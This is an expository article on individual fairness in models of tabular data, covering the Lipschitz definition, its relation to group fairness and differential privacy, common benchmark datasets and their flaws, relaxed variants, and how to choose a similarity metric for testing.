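# Individual fairness in models of structured data: the Lipschitz definition and how to test a model for violations

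## Why compare pairs of people as well as groups

Individual fairness requires automated decisions to give similar outcomes to people who are similar for the task at hand. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defined this idea mathematically. The usual alternative is group fairness, which compares averages, such as a bank's approval rates for men and women. Group measures use only these rates, while individual fairness compares two people's outcomes and requires a judgement of how alike the two people are.

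These decisions mostly come from models of structured, or tabular, data. Such a model takes one row of a table, where each column holds one feature of a person (age, income, years in their current job, number of past arrests), and returns a score or a decision. *Fairness Testing*, a survey by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), covers 100 papers on testing software for unfairness. Of these, 55 dealt with tabular data, and the most common tasks were predicting income, credit risk and reoffending.

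Some columns hold protected attributes, such as sex, race or age, on which decisions should not depend. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) takes its list from anti-discrimination law, which also covers religion, disability and sexual orientation. Other columns are proxies. The law does not protect them, but they carry information about a protected attribute, as a postcode can about race.

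The tests someone can run on a model depend on their access to it. With black-box access, a tester can only send in rows and read the results. White-box access adds the model's parameters and its gradients, which show how the result shifts as each feature changes. Chen and colleagues counted 53 black-box papers and 47 white-box ones, and they attribute the small difference to privacy rules and legal policies that keep such systems closed. They also count access to the training data as white-box, so fewer than 47 of the papers needed access to the model's internals.

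### What equal rates can hide

Statistical parity is the simplest group measure. It holds when each outcome is equally frequent in every group. For a loan decision Ŷ and a protected attribute A with possible values a and a′, the condition is

P(Ŷ = approve | A = a) = P(Ŷ = approve | A = a′).

Definitions usually allow some difference between groups. Dwork and colleagues let the two groups' distributions over outcomes differ by up to a bias ε, so the approval rates in a yes-or-no decision can differ by at most ε. Carey and Wu describe a version that uses the ratio of the rates, often with a minimum of 80 percent to match the four-fifths rule in disparate-impact law.

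Under parity, members of both groups have the same chance of a good outcome, so a person's outcome reveals nothing about their group. But parity doesn't determine which members of each group get the good outcome. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and 40 in each group would repay. The bank lends to the 40 men who would repay and to 40 women chosen at random. Both approval rates are 40 percent, so parity holds exactly. On average, though, only 16 of the 40 creditworthy women get a loan, and each of the other 24 could point to a creditworthy man who got one. Carey and Wu count it as a drawback of parity that it permits careful selection in one group and random selection in the other.

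Dwork and colleagues give three cases. In one, a minority's culture steers its best students towards science and engineering and its weaker ones towards finance, while the majority does the reverse. An organisation that doesn't know this and selects for "economics" to find the most talented people can take equal shares of both groups and still miss the minority's strongest candidates.

In the self-fulfilling prophecy, a firm deliberately chooses unqualified members of a group so that their poor record will later justify turning the group away. Dwork and colleagues add that something similar apparently happens with job interviews, where some firms make sure they interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best ones. Their source is a private communication, which is weak evidence of how common the practice is. A firm can also do the same damage without malice if it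 picks members of the group at random and they build up a bad record as a result.

Subset targeting exploits the fact that parity for a group does not guarantee parity for its subsets. An advertiser can show a product to members of a minority who are likely to want it and to members of the majority who are very unlikely to. Both groups see the advertisement at the same rate, but the people who click on it come mostly from the minority. Dwork and colleagues give a sharper example in which the protected group is people with HIV and the advertiser wants to reach those who have AIDS. A system can show the advertisement to people with HIV at the same rate as to everyone else while concentrating it on those with AIDS.

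All three scenarios are invented. They show that parity can hold while a system wrongs individuals, but they don't show how often this happens in real systems. In each scenario, the wrong becomes visible when someone compares one person's file with another's. In the case of the talented students, whoever compares the files must also know that an engineering degree in one group corresponds to a finance degree in the other. The "awareness" in the paper's title refers to this kind of knowledge. The comparison relies on a similarity metric, a stated judgement of who counts as similar to whom for the task.

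Comparing pairs of similar people can miss harm to a group, so it supplements group measures rather than replacing them. Dwork and colleagues imagine a lender whose similarity metric follows credit scores and sorts people into a high cluster and a low one. Nine tenths of a small minority fall in the low cluster. The lender then replaces the low cluster's ordinary offer with a hostile message. People within each cluster are still treated alike, so comparing similar people finds no violation. But the lender has driven away nearly all its minority customers and kept most of the others, a disparity that would be immediately visible in approval rates by group.

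### Why deleting the protected column does not help

Withholding a protected attribute such as sex from a model prevents the model from using it directly, but the attribute can still influence the decision through proxies. Chen and colleagues list this remedy as "fairness through unawareness", which requires two people with identical unprotected features to get the same prediction. A model without a column for sex satisfies that requirement automatically.

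Dwork and colleagues call the problem redundant encoding, meaning that the remaining features contain the deleted one in another form. In an informal study of Facebook users that they cite, the share of a man's male friends who were interested in men predicted whether he was too, so removing the "interested in" field would hide very little. Redlining, the practice of denying financial services to whole neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or belong to a racial minority, uses address as a proxy in the same way. Redlining is deliberate, but a model that learns from years of browsing or purchase records can pick up an encoding that neither the user nor the company knows about.

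Deleting the attribute can also cause unintended harm. The organisation that picked the wrong students did so because it ignored group membership. Without the attribute, testers also can't check how the model treats the people who have it.

### Correspondence studies

Social scientists compared matched pairs of people long before anyone applied the idea to software. Survey data had proved a poor guide to discrimination in hiring because employers see much more of an applicant than researchers do, so two workers who look alike in a survey may have looked quite different to the employer. Some researchers therefore sent pairs of trained actors, one from a minority and one White, to apply for the same jobs. But in these audit studies, the two actors always differ in more than race, and they know the purpose of the study and may play to it. The studies are also so expensive that samples are small,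 and a few badly matched pairs can drive the result.

A correspondence study replaces the actors with paper applications. British researchers began using the method around 1970. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to over 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. The fieldwork ran from July 2001 to May 2002, according to Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring*.

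The researchers began with real résumés from two job sites, removed names and contact details, and sorted them into a stronger and a weaker pool. They used Boston résumés for Chicago jobs and Chicago résumés for Boston jobs, with the schools and employers changed. They chose the names most distinctive of White and of Black children from Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979, then asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested. They dropped names that did not suggest the expected race. They typically sent four résumés to each advertisement, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave a Black-sounding name to one of the stronger résumés and one of the weaker ones.

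Applicants with White-sounding names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while those with Black-sounding names had to send about 15. Having a White-sounding name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of experience did. Better qualifications did not close the gap. Stronger résumés drew nearly 30 percent more callbacks than weaker ones among applicants with White-sounding names, but the gain was smaller among those with Black-sounding names.

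Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned the names at random, so nothing else on the résumés can explain the difference in callback rates. But a name might suggest social class as well as race. To check this, they compared the callback rate for each name with the education of mothers who gave their children that name, and found little relation. A tester who changes one feature of a record also has to consider what else that feature might indicate.

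*Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness* (Xue, Yurochkin and Sun, 2020) describes its audits of models as correspondence studies and cites Bertrand and Mullainathan as the prominent example. These audits need only black-box access to the model. In some ways, a model is easier to test than an employer. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would grow suspicious, so the hiring study had to spread its comparisons over many employers and could report only average rates. A tester can submit the same record to a model any number of times with one entry changed, and so learn how the model treats that particular person.

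Dwork and colleagues built their framework to construct fair classifiers. Given a similarity metric and a measure of the firm's loss from errors, it finds the decision rule with the lowest loss among those that treat similar people similarly. They remark only in the closing discussion that the same approach could also certify that an existing classifier is fair, or detect that it is not. The testing of models for individual fairness starts from that remark. They credit Boaz Barak with observing that the definition of fairness may then rest on data that the classifier never receives. For example, a tester who knows the applicants' race can examine a model that has no column for it.

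### Adult, German Credit and COMPAS

Most experiments on such tests use the same few public datasets. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, reviewed 558 articles on fairness published between 2014 and mid-2021 and found Adult in 118 of them, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35. All three datasets record real people, include protected attributes (or seem to) and show different rates of the predicted outcome in different groups, but they also have defects that affect what a test can show.

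The Adult dataset has 48,842 rows from the US Current Population Survey of March 1994, each with 14 features such as age, education, occupation, marital status, race and sex. The task is to predict whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. Fabris and colleagues call this task contrived because few institutions need to guess incomes this way. They also note that about 7 percent of the rows have missing values.

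The more serious objection concerns the $50,000 line. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the data back to the census files and found that 76 percent of people overall fall below the line, compared with 88 percent of Black people and 89 percent of women. A model can therefore be right about most Black people and women by predicting a low income. A standard logistic regression is 85 percent accurate overall, 91.4 percent on Black people and 92.7 percent on women, whereas models usually do worse on disadvantaged groups. When Ding and colleagues recovered the actual incomes and varied the line from $6,000 to $70,000, both accuracy and the gap in statistical parity changed substantially.

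Those results are for groups, but the income threshold probably matters for pairs as well. It helps determine where the model's decision changes, and a small difference between two people can change the outcome only near that point. Ding and colleagues offer replacement datasets built from newer census surveys, including an income task with 1,664,500 people from 2018 and a choice of income thresholds.

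German Credit is far smaller, with 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. Its 20 features cover the borrower's finances, job, housing and personal status. The label records whether the borrower kept to the contract, which 700 did and 300 did not. These figures overstate the default rate because the compilers deliberately included extra bad loans. The dataset excludes people whom the bank turned down.

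The widely used version also has wrong codes. The corrected edition, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), explains that one column combines sex with marital status and gives single men and non-single women the same code, so nobody can recover a borrower's sex from it. This invalidates any experiment that changes "sex" in German Credit to see whether the decision changes, because the altered value does not reliably represent sex. Chen and colleagues nevertheless list sex as the dataset's sensitive attribute, and *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) still cites the uncorrected release.

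COMPAS is a commercial risk score that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The name also refers to the data that the news organisation ProPublica gathered to audit the score. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. The file that most researchers use covers 7,214 people, with their age, sex, race, criminal history, current charge and score. The label is whether the person was arrested again within two years. ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and found that 3.75 percent had the wrong records attached.

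*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports a larger mistake. ProPublica dropped people it could not follow for two years unless they had already been arrested again. This wrongly left 998 repeat offenders in the file and raised the reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The false positive rates at the centre of ProPublica's story still hold after the correction, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend. But a model trained on the uncorrected file learns from an inflated reoffending rate.

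Correcting the file cannot fix the label, because an arrest reflects what the police did as well as what the defendant did. Where policing differs by race, the label and the criminal history used for the prediction will differ too. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) reviews this and other objections by Bao and colleagues, accepts them, and reports its COMPAS results only as a technical comparison with earlier work. Bao and colleagues would stop using the data to demonstrate new methods altogether.

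Many researchers still use Adult and COMPAS. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) treats them as canonical benchmarks and trains its own classifier on each. A fault in a classifier trained on COMPAS may not exist in the commercial score that Broward County's judges saw, which Xue and colleagues audited directly. Two papers that train on COMPAS may also use data on different people. Chen and colleagues give the dataset's size as 6,167, and *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) found that researchers often leave out minority groups and fail to document how they prepared their data.

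## The definition: similar people must get similar outcomes

Dwork and colleagues call a decision rule M fair if every two people x and y satisfy

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

This is the Lipschitz condition. Mathematicians call a function Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. On the right, the similarity metric d(x, y) measures how different the two people are for the task. On the left, M(x) is a probability distribution over the possible outcomes for x, such as a 0.62 chance of getting a loan and a 0.38 chance of refusal. D measures how far apart two such distributions are, and the condition requires them to be closer the more similar the two people are.

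The function d must never be negative, must give the same value in both directions, and must be zero between a person and themselves. Two different people can be at distance zero, and then their chances must be identical. Some results below also need the triangle inequality, meaning that going from x to y through a third person is never shorter than going directly. Choosing d is a separate problem, so this section takes it as given. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, call two people at a small distance "comparable" rather than similar, because they may still differ in sex or race.

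M assigns probabilities because a yes-or-no decision can't vary by degrees. If d can take any value between 0 and 1, outcomes must also be able to differ by small amounts. A fixed decision is the special case in which one outcome has probability 1.

The condition applies to every pair of people, but it does not require the decisions to be correct. A bank that gives all applicants the same 30 percent chance of a loan satisfies it, whatever d is.

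### Two distances between outcomes

Dwork and colleagues consider two choices for D. The first is total variation, which adds up the differences in probability over all outcomes a and halves the sum:

D_tv(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|.

With two outcomes, this is simply the difference between the approval chances. The second choice is the relative distance, or log-ratio distance. It takes the ratio of the two probabilities for each outcome, larger over smaller, and keeps the logarithm of the largest ratio:

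D_∞(P, Q) = max over a of log( max{ P(a)/Q(a), Q(a)/P(a) } ).

Suppose one applicant has a 0.62 chance of approval and another has 0.55. Their total variation distance is 0.07. Their log-ratio distance is 0.17, the larger of log(0.62/0.55) ≈ 0.12 for approval and log(0.45/0.38) ≈ 0.17 for refusal. If d puts the two applicants 0.10 apart, the pair passes under total variation and fails under the log-ratio. At d = 0.15, the pair still fails under the log-ratio, but a tester who compared only the approval chances would pass it by mistake.

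Total variation is never larger than the log-ratio distance, so a pair that passes under the log-ratio also passes under total variation. The two measures differ most for rare outcomes. If a system flags one person for fraud with probability 0.01 and another with probability 0.001, the total variation is only 0.009, but the log-ratio is about 2.3 because the first person is ten times as likely to be flagged. If an outcome is possible for one person and impossible for the other, the log-ratio is infinite.

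The choice of D also determines the scale of d, so a test result means little unless the tester states both. Total variation never exceeds 1, so d has to run from near 0 for similar people to near 1 for very different ones, and a distance of 1 or more places no limit on how much their outcomes can differ. The log-ratio has no upper limit, so a d far below 1 means that two people are similar, and a d far above 1 constrains their outcomes only weakly. Dwork and colleagues think the log-ratio may be the better choice for this reason.

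### Why yes/no classifiers fail at the boundary

A classifier that returns a fixed yes or no for each person puts all the probability on one outcome. The total variation distance between two people's outcomes is then 0 if they get the same answer and 1 if they get different answers. The Lipschitz condition therefore requires any two people who get different answers to be at least 1 apart in the similarity metric.

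When the features are continuous and d shrinks to zero as two records converge, a yes-or-no classifier can meet the Lipschitz condition only by giving everyone the same answer. If you gradually change an approved applicant's record into a refused applicant's, the answer flips at some point. Records on either side of that point can be as close together as you like, so their outcomes are 1 apart while d is almost 0. Multiplying d by a thousand doesn't help, because there is always another pair a thousand times closer.

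Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, prove a more general version that also covers a random choice among N yes/no classifiers, at least one of which is not constant. The random choice can meet the condition only if outcomes may differ by the distance plus an allowance of at least 1/N. For a single classifier the allowance is 1, which permits any difference in outcomes. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, find the same problem where applicants can improve their features before the decision. With a fixed threshold, for any constant multiple of the distance between applicants, some pair has outcomes that differ by more than that multiple.

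Real tables have gaps between possible values, since ages come in whole years and some columns hold only categories. A yes/no classifier can therefore meet the condition if any two people who get different answers are at least 1 apart under d. In columns such as income and age, though, one step is usually a very small difference between people, so two people one step apart who get different answers violate the condition.

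A tester who compares final decisions will find violating pairs in almost any useful model, so finding one proves little, which is a good reason to test the score behind the decision instead. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patane and colleagues, 2022) compares the probabilities that a network assigns to a class. *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha, 2020) allows a small difference in a regression model's output but requires a classifier's label to stay the same. The tester sets a tolerance for each column, and two records are close if no column differs by more than its tolerance. If a series of such small steps leads from an approved record to a refused one, at least one step must change the decision, so the model fails. The label test is more informative when the tolerance is zero for every unprotected column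 and unlimited for the protected ones. Only the protected attributes can then change, and the test becomes the attribute-change test, which John and colleagues treat as a special case of theirs.

A fair score does not guarantee fair decisions. The applicants with scores of 0.62 and 0.55 are close, but a cut-off at 0.60 approves one and refuses the other. A rule can soften its cut-offs with a lottery, but if the lottery has fixed odds, a person's chances still jump at the edge of the range it covers. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) concludes that the final decision must violate the condition there.

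Drawing the cut-off at random avoids the jump. Wu and colleagues analyse a rule that draws one number r between 0 and 1 and approves everyone whose score is at least r. The two applicants get different answers only if r lands between 0.55 and 0.62, which happens 7 percent of the time. If the bank instead held a separate lottery for each applicant, the two would get different answers 49 percent of the time (0.62 × 0.45 + 0.38 × 0.55). Dwork and colleagues' condition does not distinguish these two procedures, because each applicant's chance of approval is the same in both. Wu and colleagues use a stricter measure for such lotteries, the probability that the two applicants get different answers.

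A single random cut-off is risky because one unlucky draw can leave almost everyone without a loan. Zuo and Khalili restrict the draw to a chosen range and use a linear program to find the distribution of cut-offs with the fewest errors, subject to a limit on how concentrated it may be. If the bank picks its cut-off uniformly between 0.50 and 0.70, two people whose scores differ by 0.01 have approval chances at most 5 percentage points apart.

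Another compromise, from Wu and colleagues, sorts people into buckets so that close pairs usually share one, then draws a cut-off for each bucket. In their example, where the original score meets the condition exactly, the method has at least a 3/4 chance of producing a classifier that gives the same answer to at least 76 percent of pairs within distance 0.05. All these guarantees describe people's chances before the bank draws its cut-offs. Afterwards, the bank has an ordinary yes/no classifier, which can still give opposite answers to some close pairs.

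### Finding the best rule that meets the condition

Many rules meet the condition for a given d, so Dwork and colleagues choose among them by cost. Let L(x, a) be the firm's loss when person x gets outcome a, and let μ_x(a) be the probability that the rule gives x that outcome. The problem is to

minimise the average over x of Σ μ_x(a) L(x, a),

subject to D(μ_x, μ_y) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair, with each person's probabilities adding up to 1. The unknowns are the probabilities. Both the loss and the constraints are linear in them, or can be rewritten that way. Under the log-ratio distance, for example, the constraint becomes μ_x(a) ≤ e^{d(x, y)} μ_y(a) for each outcome. Standard software can therefore solve the problem as a linear program, whose size grows polynomially with the number of people and outcomes.

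A case with two applicants shows the trade-off. The first would repay a loan, the second would not, and d puts them 0.10 apart. Refusing the first costs the bank 1, and approving the second costs it 5. Without the Lipschitz condition, the bank would approve the first, refuse the second and lose nothing. With the condition, under total variation, the best it can do is refuse the second and give the first a 10 percent chance of approval, for an expected loss of 0.90. The bank can hardly act on the difference in default risk because d gives that difference little weight, so a bank that finds this result absurd disagrees with the choice of d.

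The program covers only a given list of people. Dwork and colleagues point out that someone who has only a sample must still extend the rule to everyone else. The number of constraints also grows quickly with the length of the list, because every pair of people adds at least one. The 1,000 borrowers in German Credit form 499,500 pairs, and the 48,842 people in Adult form about 1.2 billion.

A rule that meets the condition still meets it after post-processing, which is any further step that uses only the rule's outcome. Dwork and colleagues give the example of an advertising network that sorts web users into 66 market segments, which a credit card company uses to decide which card to show. If the network's sorting meets the condition, so does any choice of card based on the segment alone, because two people with nearly the same chance of being placed in each segment also have nearly the same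 chance of seeing each card. The guarantee no longer holds if the company adds its own data about the user.

A cut-off acts on the score M(x) itself, the 0.62 or the 0.55, rather than on an outcome drawn with that probability. It is therefore not post-processing in the same sense, and it can turn a difference of 0.07 into a difference of 1.

The Lipschitz condition is closely related to differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about a database without exposing the people in it. It requires that adding or removing one person's record change the probability of any published answer by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a small number. Dwork and colleagues show that this is the Lipschitz condition with databases in place of people, where D is the log-ratio distance and d is ε times the number of records by which two databases differ. The main difference is that in privacy d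 comes from counting records, while in fairness it requires a judgement about how similar people are.

### How large a gap between groups the condition allows

Treating similar people similarly limits the difference between two groups' average outcomes only if the groups are similar. Dwork and colleagues measure how different the groups are with the Earthmover distance, which treats them as two equal-sized heaps of earth spread over the space of possible people. The work of moving earth from x to y is the amount moved times d(x, y), and the Earthmover distance d_EM(S, T) is the least total work needed to reshape group S's heap into group T's.

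"Fairness Through Awareness" proves that if a rule meets the condition under total variation and d obeys the triangle inequality, the two groups' chances of an outcome differ by at most d_EM(S, T), the earthmover distance between the groups. If no two people are more than 1 apart under d, some such rule produces a gap of exactly that size.

The upper limit follows from matching the groups. Let h(x, y) be the amount that a transport plan moves from x in group S to y in group T, and let p(x) be the chance that x is approved. The gap between the groups' approval rates is then

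Σ h(x, y) [p(x) − p(y)] ≤ Σ h(x, y) d(x, y),

because the condition limits each bracket to d(x, y). The right-hand side is the cost of the plan. The inequality holds for every plan, including the cheapest.

To show that some rule reaches the limit, Dwork and colleagues write the search for the largest gap as a linear program. Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value, and here the dual is the transport problem. If distances are at most 1, the solution consists of valid probabilities. For the log-ratio distance, they prove only the upper limit and leave the exact value open.

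The lender example from the previous section shows how large the gap can be. The lender's similarity metric sorts people into a high and a low credit cluster, with a distance of 0 within a cluster and 1 between clusters. Of 1,000 people, 100 belong to the minority and 900 to the majority. The low cluster contains 90 people from each group, which is 90 percent of the minority and 10 percent of the majority.

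Turning the minority's distribution into the majority's requires moving 80 percent of it from the low cluster to the high one, a distance of 1, so the Earthmover distance is 0.8. A lender that approves everyone in the high cluster and refuses everyone in the low one reaches this limit, approving 10 percent of the minority and 90 percent of the majority. Although this is a yes/no rule, no pair violates the condition, because the rule's boundary runs through the empty space between the clusters. If the clusters were only 0.3 apart, no rule that met the condition could produce a gap above 24 percentage points.

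Requiring equal approval rates as well can prevent the lender from distinguishing between applicants. If the whole minority were in the low cluster, the majority's low-cluster members would have to get the same chances as the minority. Equal averages would then require the high cluster to get those chances too, so every applicant would have the same chance of approval.

Dwork and colleagues propose relaxing the condition between the groups while keeping it within each group. Their method first matches each minority member to a mix of majority members, so that the total distance is as low as possible and similar people get similar mixes. It then finds the best rule for the majority alone and gives each minority member the average treatment of their matches. In the two-cluster example, suppose the best rule for the majority is again to approve the high cluster and refuse the low one. Minority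 members in the low cluster then have an 8 in 9 chance of approval, while majority members in the same cluster get no loans. Both groups' approval rates are 90 percent. A test of all pairs would report thousands of violations that the rule's designers had knowingly accepted.

### Looser forms of the condition

Later work often puts a constant L in front of the distance, as Yurochkin and colleagues do:

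D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ L · d(x, y).

This has the same effect as multiplying every distance by L. An L above 1 allows larger differences in outcomes, in proportion to d, but people at distance zero must still get identical outcomes. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, prove that this form is equivalent to requiring that, for every ρ, changing a person's record by at most ρ, as measured by d, moves the output by at most Lρ. A tester can therefore look for violations by altering records as well as by comparing existing ones.

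The tester has to set L before the test. Taturyan and colleagues require only that L be finite, but almost every model meets that requirement on a finite dataset, because the largest ratio of outcome distance to personal distance across all pairs can serve as L. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) uses this largest ratio as a measure of unfairness and counts a model as fair if the ratio is at most 1. The applicants at 0.62 and 0.55 would have a ratio of 3.5 if the distance d between them were 0.02.

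A single constant also applies the same rate to small and large differences between people. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) gives the example of two job applicants, John and Synclair, with overall scores of 0.67 and 0.49. The whole gap comes from their marks for technical skills, 0.19 and 0.01, although their actual skills hardly differ. With one constant, the pair passes, because their scores may differ by up to 0.21. The pair fails under the paper's alternative, a function that multiplies distances up to 0.01 by 8, distances from 0.01 to 0.1 by 4, and larger distances by 2. The tester then has to justify the whole function, which can be hard.

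Another common change is to add a fixed slack τ. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, require

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′) + τ,

where f is the model's score. Dwork and colleagues' condition has τ = 0. The slack matters most for the closest pairs, because even two people at distance zero may now differ by τ. It also permits small jumps, so a score that rises in steps no higher than τ can pass. Kim and colleagues' scores run from −1 to 1, twice the width of a probability scale, so a slack of 0.10 there corresponds to 0.05 in probability. Wu and colleagues use a constant and a slack together.

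John et al. and Benussi et al. use thresholds instead. Any two people within distance ε of each other must get outcomes within δ of each other, and pairs further apart than ε are exempt. A pair can satisfy this definition and violate the Lipschitz one, or the reverse, although Benussi et al. call theirs a slight variation on the Lipschitz property. The table applies four versions of the definition to three invented pairs, with total variation as the outcome distance.

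| Version | Distance 0, outcomes 0.05 apart | Distance 0.02, outcomes 0.07 apart | Distance 0.60, outcomes 0.70 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original condition | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Constant L = 4 | Fails | Passes (limit 0.08) | Passes (no effective limit) |
| Slack τ = 0.06 | Passes (limit 0.06) | Passes (limit 0.08) | Fails (limit 0.66) |
| Thresholds ε = 0.05, δ = 0.06 | Passes (limit 0.06) | Fails (limit 0.06) | Not compared |

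Some versions let a share of pairs violate the condition by any amount. In *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, Rothblum and Yona (2018) require that two people drawn at random from the population have at most probability α of violating the condition by more than a small slack. They chose this form because a model that meets the exact condition on a sample of people may still violate it in the population. The weaker requirement carries over to the population, given a large enough sample and a limited class of models, but Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that it leaves individuals and small groups unprotected. With α = 0.01, a model could treat 500 people in a city of 100,000 unfairly compared with everyone else and still meet the requirement, because pairs that include exactly one of them make up just under 1 percent of all pairs.

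Kim and colleagues average over sets of pairs instead. For each set in a chosen collection, the average difference in scores may not exceed the average distance plus the slack τ. A set can meet this requirement even if some of its pairs violate the individual condition, but the average limits how many can violate it by a large amount. For example, if the average distance plus τ is 0.02, at least 90 percent of the pairs in the set must meet the individual condition with a slack of 0.20. The protection depends on which sets the collection includes. If it includes only broad comparisons, such as one race with another, a model can still treat qualified members of one group worse than unqualified members of the other. If it includes every pair as its own set, the requirement is again the individual condition with slack τ.

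## Choosing and checking the similarity metric

A tester needs a similarity metric to apply the Lipschitz condition, and many tasks have no widely accepted one. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the availability of a metric "one of the most challenging aspects" of their framework. They expect a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to continual refinement. Ideally it would capture who is truly similar to whom, but they write that in practice it will most likely be society's best current approximation.

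Some organisations already use a similarity metric without calling it one. Lenders compare applicants by credit score, and colleges combine grades with test scores. A tester could adopt the credit score, but Kim and colleagues warn that these scores may encode past discrimination, and a tester who relied on them would then accept the effects of that discrimination. The tester also has to decide how much work to put into the metric, since the options range from a one-line rule to a survey of dozens of people.

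### Zero distance when only protected attributes differ

The quickest metric to define puts two people at distance zero if their records match in every unprotected column, and infinitely far apart otherwise. Only pairs at distance zero then constrain the model, so checking for violations becomes the attribute-change test. Nobody has to decide how much a year of age or a thousand dollars of income matters. A failure is also hard to justify, because the two records differ only in protected attributes, which should not count.

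This metric puts almost everyone infinitely far from everyone else, so it places no limit on how differently a model treats two applicants with incomes of $40,000 and $40,001. It also can't be used to detect proxies for protected attributes, because a model without protected columns passes automatically.

Even choosing which columns to treat as protected takes judgement. The Adult data has a relationship column, with values such as husband and wife, as well as a sex column. Yurochkin and colleagues trained a network on Adult after removing sex, race and a combination of other features that predicts sex. Changing a person's sex and race never altered the network's decision, so a tester who treated only those two columns as protected would have found no violations. But changing husband to wife, or the reverse, altered about 13 percent of decisions.

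### A weighted distance over the features

A weighted distance lets a tester compare people whose records are close without being identical. It adds up the squared differences between two records, with a weight w_k for each column k:

d(x, y)² = Σ w_k (x_k − y_k)².

Protected columns get a weight of zero. Anyone can read and dispute the weights, which suits a metric that is meant to be public. But the units and codes in the table also affect how much each column counts, and the listed weights don't show this.

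One invented loan applicant is a 30-year-old clerk who earns $40,000, and another is a 36-year-old driver who earns $42,000. The table gives the distance between them when every weight is 1. Standardising a column means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which is 12 years for age and $20,000 for income in this example.

| How the table records the two applicants | Distance |
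|---|---|
| Age in years, income in dollars | 2,000 |
| Age in years, income in thousands of dollars | 6.3 |
| Age and income standardised | 0.51 |
| The same, plus occupation as a number (clerk 1, driver 5) | 4.03 |
| The same, plus occupation as a number (clerk 1, driver 2) | 1.12 |
| The same, plus a yes-or-no column for each occupation | 1.50 |

If income is measured in dollars, it accounts for almost all of the distance. If it is measured in thousands of dollars, age accounts for 90 percent of the squared distance between the same applicants. Standardising removes this dependence on units but makes the metric depend on the dataset. At a bank where incomes vary less, with a standard deviation of $5,000, the same $2,000 gap would count four times as much.

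Numbering the occupations gives them an order that they don't have, so the distance depends on how someone arranged the list. Using a separate yes-or-no column for each occupation, known as one-hot encoding, avoids this and puts any two occupations √2 apart. This is still a judgement about how similar people are, since in this example it makes a change of occupation count as much as an age difference of 17 years or an income difference of $28,000.

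Yurochkin and colleagues standardised the continuous columns of the Adult dataset and one-hot coded the categorical ones. They also dropped one of its two education columns, which record the same information as a label and as a number. Keeping both would count every difference in education twice.

A more general version, the Mahalanobis distance, replaces the list of weights with a matrix M:

d(x, y)² = (x − y)ᵀ M (x − y).

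The matrix can also let differences in two features interact. For example, the distance between two defendants can be smaller when the older one has more previous arrests than when the older one has fewer. A matrix applies only to the columns for which someone chose it. Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, fitted matrices to people's judgements of defendants described by seven features, including sex and the severity of the charge. A later experiment in the same paper applied those matrices to records in which two COMPAS scores replaced sex and charge severity. Shah acknowledges that the resulting distances don't represent people's judgements of similarity, because those judgements were about different columns.

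### Learning which differences to ignore

Instead of choosing weights by hand, a tester can use data to find the proxies and stop them from counting. The best-known method is the sensitive-subspace metric of Yurochkin and colleagues, which takes four steps:

1. Collect records of people whose protected attribute is known. A small subset of the data is enough.
2. Fit a classifier that predicts the protected attribute from the features. Yurochkin and colleagues use softmax regression, a form of logistic regression that handles any number of groups. It produces a vector of coefficients for each group, and a feature that predicts membership strongly gets a large coefficient.
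3. Take the span of these vectors, meaning every direction that some combination of them can produce. This is the sensitive subspace.
4. For any two people, remove the part of their difference that lies in the subspace and measure the length of the rest.

In symbols, if P is the matrix that projects a vector onto the sensitive subspace and I is the identity matrix, the metric is

d(x, y)² = (x − y)ᵀ (I − P) (x − y).

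Suppose there are two features and the sensitive direction is the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). If two people differ by (3, 4), the part of this difference along the sensitive direction has length 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Removing that part means subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which leaves a distance of 0. If two people differ by (4, −3), the part along the sensitive direction has length 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0, so nothing is removed and the distance is √(16 + 9) = 5. The ordinary Euclidean distance is 5 for both pairs.

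Most differences fall between these extremes. If two people differ by 5 in the first feature alone, the part of that difference along the sensitive direction is (1.8, 2.4). Removing it leaves (3.2, −2.4), which has length 4. A difference of 5 in the second feature alone shrinks to 3, because that feature is the stronger predictor of the protected attribute.

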